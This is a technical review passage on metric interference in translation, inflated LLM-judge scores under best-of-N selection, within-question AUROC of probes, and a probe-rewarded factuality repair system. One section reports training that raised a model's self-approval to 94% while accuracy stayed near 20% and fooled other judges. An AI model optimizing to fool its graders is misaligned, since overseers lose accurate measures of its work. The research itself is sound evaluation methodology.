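*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) also found this pattern with three variants of MBR decoding, and in summarisation as well as translation. Selecting among 256 English–German candidates with COMET raised the COMET grade from 75.1 to 83.1 but lowered BLEU from 23.2 to 22.7.

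The proposed remedy starts from the full table of scores u(hᵢ, yⱼ), with one row for each candidate. It uses singular value decomposition to split the table into components, keeps only the strongest ones, and then selects the candidate with the highest row average. This removes irregular scores, and when the selecting metric was neural, scores on other metrics improved. A consistent bias is harder to remove. If a metric overrates fluent text against every reference, that bias is a regular pattern in the table and could remain in the components that are kept.

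### Metric interference and how to adjust for it

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the general problem metric interference. Normally, a metric M gives the grade M(x, h(x), r), where x is the source text, h(x) the system's output and r the reference. Under interference, the grade becomes

M(x, h(x; M′), r)

because a metric M′ has influenced the output. M′ can be M itself or a metric that shares its errors. Interference is direct when M′ chooses among finished outputs, and indirect when it affects the model's weights, for example by selecting the training data.

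One study of direct interference sampled 20 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter translation model and applied MBR decoding with each of four metrics. For English to Chinese, selecting by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8.

They then looked at individual translations. For comparison, they replaced the model with a 70-billion-parameter version, which improved translations without using a metric to select them. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When the improvement came from COMET selection, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63%, and for about 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Translations with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. According to a published conversion from COMET points to human preferences, a gain of that size would normally mean people prefer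 the new system 95% of the time. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET in the same way but less strongly. A comparison of COMET with human ratings showed a similar distortion.

Interference can change the outcome of a competition. WMT is an annual conference that evaluates machine translation systems. In 2024, one of those systems used COMET to select its translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs that Pombal and colleagues studied, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

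Pombal and colleagues propose an adjustment called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It estimates the grade a translation would have received without interference. They take translations from a system that did not use COMET and train a model to predict each one's COMET grade from its grades on other metrics. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then replace the affected system's COMET grades with the model's predictions. If translations with unchanged chrF and slightly better scores on other metrics normally gain nothing on COMET, the adjustment removes the two extra points.

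MINTADJUST's measured benefit was small in the main test. Pombal and colleagues scored each method by how closely its pairwise rankings of systems, and the confidence in those rankings, matched those of human raters, with 1 as a perfect match. MINTADJUST scored 0.828, the same as unadjusted COMET to three decimal places. Among the strongest systems, it scored 0.685, against 0.678 for COMET. A version trained on more systems, and only on metrics that use references, reached 0.866 across all systems. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because this version was the best of 18 compared on the same test data.

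Selection by COMET also inflates the related metrics that the model uses as inputs, so the adjustment can leave part of the inflation in place. The method also assumes that metrics relate to each other the same way for selected and ordinary translations. If selection produces good translations with unusual wording, lexical metrics may fall, and the model will count a real improvement as interference. Even a correct prediction restores only the normal COMET grade, including any errors that COMET makes on ordinary translations.

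The WMT organisers instead combine several kinds of metric. For most language pairs, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, averaged two language-model judges, two reference-based neural metrics and a QE metric. They warn that the ranking may still favour systems that select among candidates. The neural metrics are highly correlated, and some competitors had used one of the judging methods as a reward in training. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, therefore report human evaluations for half of the 30 language pairs. But the organisers could not afford to have people rate every system, so they used the automatic ranking to choose which ones to include. A system with an inflated score could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation.

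### Language-model judges

A language model can also judge whether an answer is correct, and such judges are subject to interference too. In a Chinese–English test by Pombal and colleagues, selecting outputs with the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Programming offers a clearer standard than translation, because unit tests can check a program's results by running it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 problems. The same model then judged the programs without seeing a solution or the test results, and the system returned a program the model had accepted whenever there was one.

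| Programs to choose from | Judge's pass rate | Unit-test pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The judge's verdicts implied a gain of 41 percentage points, but the true gain was 2. One reason is that a larger set gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong program. If it accepts each wrong program with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others, it will accept at least one of 16 wrong programs 97% of the time.

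Zhou also gives a formula for the gap. If a is the true accuracy of the returned answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·m

A judge can overstate accuracy by at most 1 − a, where a is the fraction of returned answers that are correct. When 90% are correct, the limit is 10 points. At 29% accuracy the limit is 71 points, and the measured gap was not far below that.

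Using a judge with 8 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion reduced the gap at 16 programs to 0.38. The wording of the instructions could matter even more. On the same programs, the gap for a Llama judge was −0.11 under strict instructions, meaning that it rejected too many programs, and +0.72 under lenient ones.

Selection by a judge can also produce gains that another grader confirms. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models each answered 400 open-ended questions about science and medicine. One of two judges scored each answer from 0 to 100 and selected the highest, and a third, larger model graded the selected answers. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. The average grade of all the candidates stayed close to that of a single answer, so the gain came from selection.

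The grader was only partly independent of the judges. It used the same rubrics (lists of marking criteria), so if a judge selected answers that satisfied the rubric but were poor in ways it did not cover, the grader would miss those flaws too. The grader also belonged to the same model family as one judge, although selection by the judge from another developer also produced gains in every setting. Using a judge did not always raise the grades. When a judge guided an answer step by step instead of choosing among finished answers, one model's science grade fell from 55.1 to 40.5 at the smallest search budget.

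### An inflated gain and no gain

The coding and rubric experiments show why inflation alone doesn't reveal whether selection helped. For any grader,

measured gain = true gain + change in the grader's average error

In the coding experiment, almost all of the measured gain came from a change in error. In the normal model of the winner's curse with equal variances, half of the gain in the selector's score is real. The selector's score rises in both cases, so a team needs another measure to distinguish them.

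Selection produced large real gains in one translation study. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used a QE metric to choose among up to 1,024 translations. Four bilingual raters compared the selected English–Japanese translations with single samples on 50 segments for each model size. Selection raised the average rating from 44.7 to 67.4 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 69.4 to 74.6 for one with 72 billion. Much of this improvement did not show up in BLEU or chrF++, so an adjustment based on such lexical metrics might have removed a real gain.

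This result seems to conflict with the finding that selection by a single metric did not beat greedy decoding, but the two experiments used different baselines. Tan and colleagues compared selection with one random sample, drawn at a setting that allows unlikely words, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding. Avoiding a bad random sample is easier than improving on a good default translation. The experiments also used different models, metrics and languages, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

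The same selector can also fail on other data. In English-to-Icelandic translation, neural grades rose steadily as Tan and colleagues added candidates, but lexical grades fell for all but the largest model. The selected translations often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, which neither the selecting metric nor the neural graders detected.

### Why a different grader can share the selector's errors

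A grader that is unbiased on ordinary answers can still overrate selected ones. Suppose the selector's score is S = T + C + E and the grader's is G = T + C + F, where T is true quality, C is an error that both scores share, and E and F are separate errors. All four are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Let T have variance 1, and let C and E each have variance 0.5.

When the selector chooses among four answers, the winner's-curse formula gives the chosen answer an expected score of 1.46. Of this, 0.73 is true quality, 0.36 is the shared error and 0.36 is the selector's own error. The grader's average score for that answer is 0.73 + 0.36 = 1.09, which overstates the gain by half. The grader's own error, F, adds nothing on average, however large it is, because it did not affect the selection. A noisy grader whose errors are unrelated to the selector's is therefore unbiased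 here. A larger test reduces that grader's noise, but it does not remove the bias of a grader that shares the selector's errors, even a precise one.

Shared errors can come from similar training. Pombal and colleagues note that most neural translation metrics have similar architectures and training data. Shared errors can also come from general tendencies of language models. *ContrastScore* (2025) describes evaluator biases toward longer texts and toward sentences to which the model assigns high probability. A grader from another company may well have both biases.

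Zhou directly measured how much judges' errors overlap. Three judges, two from one model family and one from another, all accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Optimising against judges can make the overlap worse. In another experiment, Zhou trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that the model itself judged correct. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from two other developers also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. Requiring unanimous approval from three model families did not prevent this, as the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 44% to 65%. When Zhou used unanimous approval as the training reward, a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

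Ensembles of translation metrics worked better, probably because their members made more varied errors. A lexical metric doesn't reward fluent writing as such, whereas Zhou's judges all seem to have relied on how plausible an answer looked. Training also optimizes a score more strongly than choosing among 128 samples does, because it can make the model produce plausible errors more often.

Changing how a judge reaches its verdict can help more than adding similar judges. Zhou required a judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. On the mathematics problems, this judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to solve the problem but did not have to commit to an answer first. If the judge's answer is independent of the candidate, it can approve a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed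 its own error rate on those problems. The method requires a capable judge. In the coding experiment, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

### What carries over to activation-based detectors

The highest probe score is no better evidence of quality than the highest metric score. If the grader that labelled a probe's training answers also grades the answers the probe selects, it can grade them too highly, for the same reason that MetricX overrated MetricX-QE's selections. This can also happen when training uses a probe's score as a reward.

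The size of the bias can't be assumed to be the same for probes. None of these experiments selected outputs with a probe, and a probe's errors may differ from those of a system that reads only text. A probe might be less sensitive to fluent wording, or it might respond to the model's familiarity with a topic, which a text-based grader could miss. The overlap between the selector's errors and the grader's has to be measured for each pair, on answers with trusted labels.

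Many language model answers are also easier to check than translations. A team can compare a number with the known solution or run a program's tests, which avoids most of the errors that neural graders share. Where such checks exist, grading the selected answers directly is simpler and needs fewer assumptions than adapting MINTADJUST, which would require learning how the probe's score normally relates to other scores on unselected answers.

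Activation editing adds a problem that translation metrics do not have. If a developer adds αv to the activations h and reads a linear probe at the same place, the new score is

w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

The score changes by α(w·v) even if the text stays the same. When v points in the probe's direction and α is positive, the score always rises. The developer can avoid this automatic increase by running the finished text through the unedited model and reading the probe there, but still needs an independent grader to find out whether the answer improved.

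## Repeated-sampling studies: ranking questions is not ranking answers

Even when an independent grader supplies correct labels, a high AUROC doesn't show that a detector can choose between answers to the same question, as best-of-N selection requires. Most reported AUROCs mix answers to many questions, so a detector can do well by recognising which questions are easy. Researchers can separate these two abilities by sampling several answers to every question.

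### Splitting AUROC by question

AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, which may come from the same question or from different ones. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the measure accordingly:

pooled AUROC = λ·within + (1 − λ)·between

Here λ is the share of pairs whose answers come from the same question, "within" is the AUROC over those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC over the rest. If question q has c_q correct and w_q incorrect answers, then

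λ = Σ c_q·w_q / (Σ c_q · Σ w_q)

In the earlier example with four questions, the 8 correct and 8 incorrect answers form 64 pairs. In 10 of these pairs, both answers are to the same question, so λ is 0.16. The probe orders 8 of those 10 pairs correctly and 49 of the other 54. Its within-question AUROC is therefore 0.80 and its between-question AUROC is 0.91, which combine to give the pooled 0.89.

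In real test sets λ is far smaller. If 1,000 questions all have the same mix of correct and incorrect answers, λ is 0.001. Improving the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.0005 if nothing else changed. Sampling more answers to each question barely raises λ, because it adds within-question and cross-question pairs in nearly the same proportion.

Bulut describes one answer per question as the standard design. This design produces no same-question pairs, so λ is 0 and the pooled AUROC equals the between-question AUROC. The test therefore provides no information about selection, however many questions it includes.

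Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. For one question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. For the other, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. The 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers form 100 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same question (all tied) | 18 | 9 |
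| Correct answer from the easy question, incorrect from the hard one | 81 | 81 |
| Correct answer from the hard question, incorrect from the easy one | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.9, but the within-question AUROC is 0.5 for both questions. Best-of-N with this score would pick at random among tied answers and be right half the time on average, the same as without a detector.

Studies average the within-question AUROC in two ways. Some weight every pair equally, as in the formula for λ, while others compute an AUROC for each question and average those. In the four-question example, three questions have both correct and incorrect answers, with AUROCs of 0.5, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.83, compared with 0.80 when pairs are weighted equally.

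### Certainty scores on repeated answers

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap in five reasoning models on three benchmarks, two of competition mathematics problems and one of hard science questions. They sampled about 660,000 answers and gave each one four certainty scores. All four scores are calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, so none is a probe. One score, the logit gap, is the difference in log probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the answer.

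The table shows the logit gap's AUROC with pairs weighted equally and the three benchmarks averaged.

| Model | Within-question AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.799 |

On average, 99% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC almost equals the between-question AUROC of 0.801. For Gemma 4-26B, the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.763 but ordered answers to the same question no better than chance. AUROC was higher between questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

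Part of this gap comes from which questions each figure includes. Questions that the model always or never answers correctly contribute nothing to the within-question AUROC, but they are the easiest to rank against others. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. The share of question pairs in which the question with higher accuracy also had the higher average logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The within-question AUROC was 0.615 with questions weighted equally, and the 95% interval for the remaining difference included zero. The logit gap is therefore not clearly worse at ranking answers than at ranking questions of intermediate difficulty. Much of its high pooled AUROC still comes from very easy and very hard questions, where selecting among answers can change nothing.

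Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* that existing measures of confidence compare answers to different questions, and they proposed one that compares only answers to the same question.

### Probes that detect difficulty

Bulut found a larger gap with a hidden-state probe, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 answers each from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe that read the activations after four generated tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 published for a similar probe. On the 22 problems with enough variation in outcome, the same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem AUROC stayed near chance at all ten positions Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token, which suggests that the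 probe had been reading traces of the prompt that faded as the answer grew.

Problem difficulty alone can produce an AUROC within the range published for probes of reasoning outcomes, which is 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut scored each of 192,315 answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 by the share of the *other* answers to the same problem that were correct. This score uses neither the answer's text nor the problem's, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873.

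Because this baseline leaves out each answer's own label, it ranks incorrect answers above correct ones within a question. If five of ten answers are correct, each correct answer scores 4/9 and each incorrect one scores 5/9, so the within-question AUROC is 0. A researcher who uses this baseline should still compare a probe's within-question AUROC with 0.5, the value for any score that is the same for every answer to a question.

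One probe scoring at chance doesn't prove that the activations contain no usable information. Bulut also trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average activation, so that it could not learn from differences between problems. This probe reached 0.556 at the 32nd token. In a separate check at the fourth token, the signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems, and in two of those three the wrong answers were much shorter than the correct ones.

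Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found the same pattern in agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. They used recordings of two models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. Probes on the first ten turns or fewer had an average within-task AUROC of 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the second. For the second model, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far beat the best probe on pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09, but its within-task AUROC was 0.50. The results for that model rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

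Probes that read later in an answer do better. Xi and colleagues, whose probe reads the last token before the answer, sampled ten answers to each question and computed both figures for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Within-question AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.587 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 0.561 | 0.705 |

Across the four datasets, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for this model and 0.637 for a second one. Counting how many of the ten samples gave the same answer scored 0.637 and 0.669. The probe therefore detects something about individual answers, but it ranks them only about as well as a count that needs no access to activations. This explains why choosing the answer with the highest probe score was only about as accurate as returning the most common one.

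Certainty scores follow the same timing. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the first tokens of an answer indicated how hard the question was, but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the information that distinguished them came near the end of the answer.

### Recovery: how much of the possible gain selection achieves

Within-question AUROC is an imperfect guide to best-of-N performance, because it counts every pair of correct and incorrect answers, while best-of-N uses only the top score. Suppose a question has five correct and five incorrect answers. One incorrect answer has the highest score, and all five correct answers score above the other four incorrect ones. The AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80, but best-of-N returns an incorrect answer.

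Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures the outcome of selection directly:

recovery = (quality of selected answers − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

All three terms are averages over questions. A recovery of 0% means selection is no better than chance, and 100% means it always finds the best answer. The numerator is the steering value relative to a random pick. In the four-question example, recovery is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1.00 − 0.50) = 50%. For Kirin's probe, which chose among a looped model's answers, recovery is 69%, calculated from the published counts.

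Landesberg tested a language-model judge, GPT-5, rather than a probe. The judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with a reference quality score that came with the data. Subtracting each prompt's average from both scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Selecting answers by the judge's scores recovered 21% of the possible gain and picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picks.

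The correlations differ because most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores). The judge's scores agreed with the reference scores on which prompts had worse answers, but this did not help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt.

In the normal model of the winner's curse, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, which would predict 27%, not far from the actual 21%. The global correlation would predict 47%. Results for five other judges on 500 of the prompts also roughly fit this rule:

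| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The rule can fail. One pilot sampled four fresh answers to each of 24 prompts from a single model, which is closer to how developers use best-of-N. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

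Recovery also depends on the candidates. The data included one deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main test. Including these answers raised recovery from 21% to 67% and the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. A team should therefore measure recovery on the kind of candidates its system will produce.

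### Ties and pairwise judging

The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt received identical scores about 67% of the time, and the top score was almost always shared, so the system had to pick at random among the tied answers. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If they all tie, the expected quality is about 0.74 and recovery is zero.

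Leaving ties out of an accuracy figure hides this loss. Where the judge's scores differed, they agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right lowered the figure to 55.2%.

To test whether the judge could distinguish answers it had scored equally, Landesberg showed it two answers together and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied even though the reference ranked one answer higher. The direct comparison picked a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Coarse scoring had therefore discarded much of the judge's information about which answer was better. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with an unhelpful answer, which inflated recovery for both methods.

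Pairwise judging does not always help. When Landesberg compared all six pairs among four answers, recovery was lower than with separate scores. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, recovery was 12% with pairwise judging and 26% with separate scores. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 69% and 80%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

Recalibrating the scores left recovery almost unchanged too. A rescaling that never reverses the order of two scores raised the five judges' global correlation by about 23% on average, but it can't separate tied answers or reorder the others. A probe's score is continuous, so exact ties should be rare unless the developer rounds it. Poor ordering is therefore more likely than ties to be a probe's main weakness in selecting answers.

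### What ranking questions is good for

A detector that ranks only questions can still be valuable. A system can use it to abstain from questions it will probably get wrong, route them to a stronger model or a person, or decide how many answers to sample. These decisions depend on comparing questions, so a high pooled AUROC is relevant evidence for them, but it is not evidence that the detector can select among answers to the same question.

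Zhou and colleagues used the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to sample for each question. Their system kept sampling until 32 answers exceeded a certainty threshold or it had drawn 256. Compared with always drawing 256, this cut generated tokens by 82%, while majority-vote accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%. Giving more weight to answers with a high logit gap over their last 500 tokens then raised accuracy to 79.5%. Most of the benefit came from ranking questions, and the weaker signal about individual answers added about one point.

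Question-level information can also improve stated confidence. Xi and colleagues trained a model to state their probe's estimate in words. They then replaced each training answer's probe score with the average score for its question, which removed the differences between answers to the same question. Calibration error on new datasets fell from 0.113 to 0.099.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared both kinds of decision by replaying recorded agent runs under a limit on total tokens. With 2 million tokens, attempting tasks in order of another model's success rate per token solved about 167 of 500 tasks. Ranking them with the true success rates instead solved 173, and taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Both rankings used each task's average token use, which a new system would have to estimate.

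Stopping a run that seems likely to fail requires information about that run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a monitor that stopped such runs after five turns, but it did not increase the number of tasks solved at any budget. They then simulated monitors of different quality on the same tasks. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with the larger of two budgets and 0.93 with the smaller, whereas the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

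## Experiments in which hidden-state detectors choose or correct answers

The early monitors failed because they could barely distinguish good runs from bad runs at the same task. Detectors that read a finished claim or answer have more information, and researchers have used them to correct false claims and to pick one answer from many. The reported gains range from none to large. To compare these results, readers need to know who labelled the answers, whether the same source graded the final output, and what the baseline was.

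### How Features as Rewards repairs false claims

The system that Prasad and colleagues describe in *Features as Rewards* works on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The questions call for long factual answers, each with about 64 checkable claims. The system has four probes, all trained on the original model's activations:

- The localization probe marks which tokens make up a claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
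- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the part of the claim that was wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, supplied the labels. It extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice using web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. About 65% of the claims were labeled true, 23% false and 12% undecided. Gemini also graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims.

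Reinforcement learning then trained Gemma to write better repairs. Given a flagged claim in a separate context, Gemma wrote several repairs. The correction and retraction probes scored them, and training made high-scoring repairs more likely. The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. Scoring repairs with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check them.

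Training never rewarded the model for standing by a claim. The trained model changed or withdrew nearly every true claim that the detector wrongly flagged, whereas the original model left 37% of them unchanged.

In the finished system, when the detector flags a claim, Gemma writes a repair. The system inserts the repair after the claim, and Gemma continues the answer from there. With best-of-32 selection, Gemma writes 32 repairs. The system takes a majority vote on whether to correct, retract or keep the claim, then uses the highest-scoring repair of the winning kind.

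Prasad and colleagues split the data by question, with 20,040 questions for training, 1,024 for validation and 999 for the final test. Gemini graded the test answers with the same prompts and search tools that had produced the training labels. The main baseline was the original Gemma without repairs.

### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims. The published counts, averaged over three random seeds, show how it arises.

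| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no repairs inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Repairs inserted, but not yet credited | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Repairs credited, and damage to true claims counted | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the last step measures the repairs themselves. According to Gemini's grading, the system repaired 3.1 false claims per answer, but it also disrupted 0.9 true claims. Of the false claims the detector caught, the system corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

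A retraction removes a false claim without supplying the truth, and some corrections only make the original claim vaguer. In one example, Gemma cited a nonexistent 2010 study by "Weinberg et al." Gemini graded the error as fixed after Gemma withdrew the citation and wrote that numerous studies supported the general point.

The largest contribution, 35 points, is indirect, because Gemma made fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after a repair. It may have avoided errors that would have built on the first one, or the repair may have made it more cautious. Much of this effect does not depend on the training. In a summary of the work, Prasad and colleagues report that inserting repairs reduced later false claims by 24.9% even with the original model.

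It is unclear how much of the 35 points comes from the detector. Inserting repairs after randomly chosen claims, or reminding the model to check its facts, might also make it more careful, but the reported comparisons include neither. The 58% is therefore the steering value of the whole system compared with no intervention, and the detector's choice of which claims to flag could contribute much less.

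The drop in the number of claims can account for only a small part of the result. The system makes about 59 claims per answer, down from 64, but the share of claims that are false falls by 55%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded repairs, using the same detector and inserted repairs, achieved a 39% reduction in a single run.

Repairs can also damage an answer in ways that a count of false claims does not fully capture. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the answer. In one of them, Gemma generated a false statement that it did not know the legal case the user had asked about, then alternated between discussing the case and retracting earlier statements.

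### What best-of-32 selection adds

With one attempt per claim, the original model repaired 17% of the false claims that the detector caught. Choosing among 32 attempts with the probes raised this to 31%, and choosing among 256 raised it to 34%. When Gemma instead rated the same 256 attempts in words, the success rate was 22%. Both methods used the same majority vote, so the 12-point difference came from the scores.

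Best-of-N selection helped the trained model much less. False claims fell by 56.6% overall with a single repair and by 58.0% with best-of-32 (calculated from the published counts), so nearly all of the reduction came without selection. Training had probably already taught the model to write the kind of repair that the probes score highly.

### An AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 0.56

The classification probe's validation AUROC of 0.94 cannot be compared directly with its precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.56 in the finished system, because precision and recall were measured at a single threshold, 0.7. Prasad and colleagues did not tune this threshold for the test.

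A rough calculation shows that an AUROC of 0.94 is compatible with the recall of 0.56 that Prasad and colleagues measured. If the scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.94 puts their means 2.2 standard deviations apart. In the finished system, the detector flagged about 1.9% of the claims that Gemini had not labelled false. At that false alarm rate, the calculation predicts a recall of 0.55, almost exactly the measured 0.56. The real scores may not be normally distributed, so this does not prove that the AUROC stayed at 0.94, but the measured recall is no evidence that it fell.

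The two tests differed in their activations, their method of marking out claims, and their topics. Questions about law and citations made up 12% of the validation set but half of the test set.

Precision and recall were based on slightly different sets of false claims. If the detector flagged a false claim that Gemini's extraction had missed, a further check could count the flag as correct and so raise precision, but the total used for recall did not include that claim.

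A better comparison keeps the threshold and the test questions the same and changes only the steering. The published counts allow this:

| Answers tested | Share of claims that were false | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% | 0.90 | 0.62 | 2.6% |
| Trained model, no repairs inserted | 24.9% | 0.88 | 0.61 | 2.6% |
| Trained model, repairs inserted | 16.3% | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1.9% |

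The detector's precision and recall both fell as the system made fewer false claims. The declines are much smaller than a comparison of 0.94 with 0.56 would suggest.

### Calibration when the error rate changes

Precision fell partly because the error rate fell. When fewer claims are false, there are fewer errors to catch and more true claims that can set off a false alarm. If recall and the false alarm rate had stayed at the values measured on the original model, precision would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.82 when the share of false claims reached 16.3%. It fell only to 0.85 because the false alarm rate also fell.

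The same change affects calibration. Let q be a claim's estimated probability of being false, from a detector that is calibrated on data where a share r of claims is false. If that share changes to r′ but the scores of true claims and of false claims each keep the same distribution, the correct probability q′ is given by

q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × [r′/(1 − r′)] / [r/(1 − r)]

Suppose the detector is calibrated on the original model's answers, where 27.6% of claims are false. If that share then falls to 16.3%, only 54% of claims with a score of 0.7 are false. The detector still ranks claims as well as before, but its probabilities are too high.

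This formula does not apply to best-of-N selection, because selection changes the error rate in a different way. Favouring high scores changes the distribution of scores among both correct and incorrect answers, so a detector can become overconfident even if the error rate stays the same.

For example, suppose half of all questions are easy, with 80% of sampled answers correct, and half are hard, with 20% correct. A detector gives a high score to 80% of the answers to easy questions and 20% of the answers to hard ones, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Overall, 68% of high-scoring answers and 32% of low-scoring answers are correct. If the detector outputs 0.68 and 0.32 as the probabilities that these answers are correct, it is perfectly calibrated.

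Now a system returns the highest-scoring of four answers. For nearly all easy questions, at least one of the four gets the high score of 0.68, but this also happens for 59% of hard questions. Only 58% of the returned answers with that score are correct. The average reported probability of being correct rises from 0.50 to 0.61, while accuracy stays at 50%.

The detector's scores in this example carry information about the question but none about the individual answer, which is nearly true of many probes. If each probability already took into account the question and the other answers' scores, it would stay accurate after selection. Good calibration on unselected answers doesn't show that the probabilities meet this condition.

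### One grader for labels and results

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that "most labels are internally consistent by construction" because the two steps share prompts and tools. They manually checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples, repeating the web searches and reviewing Gemini's verdicts, but do not report an error rate.

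The concern, as with related translation metrics, is that the probes may have learned Gemini's mistakes, which training and selection would then favour.

This problem could most affect the 13 points from successful repairs. If a third of the repairs that Gemini labeled successful were failures, the total reduction would be 52% instead of 58%. If all of them were failures, it would still be about 40%, assuming Gemini's counts of the other false claims were accurate.

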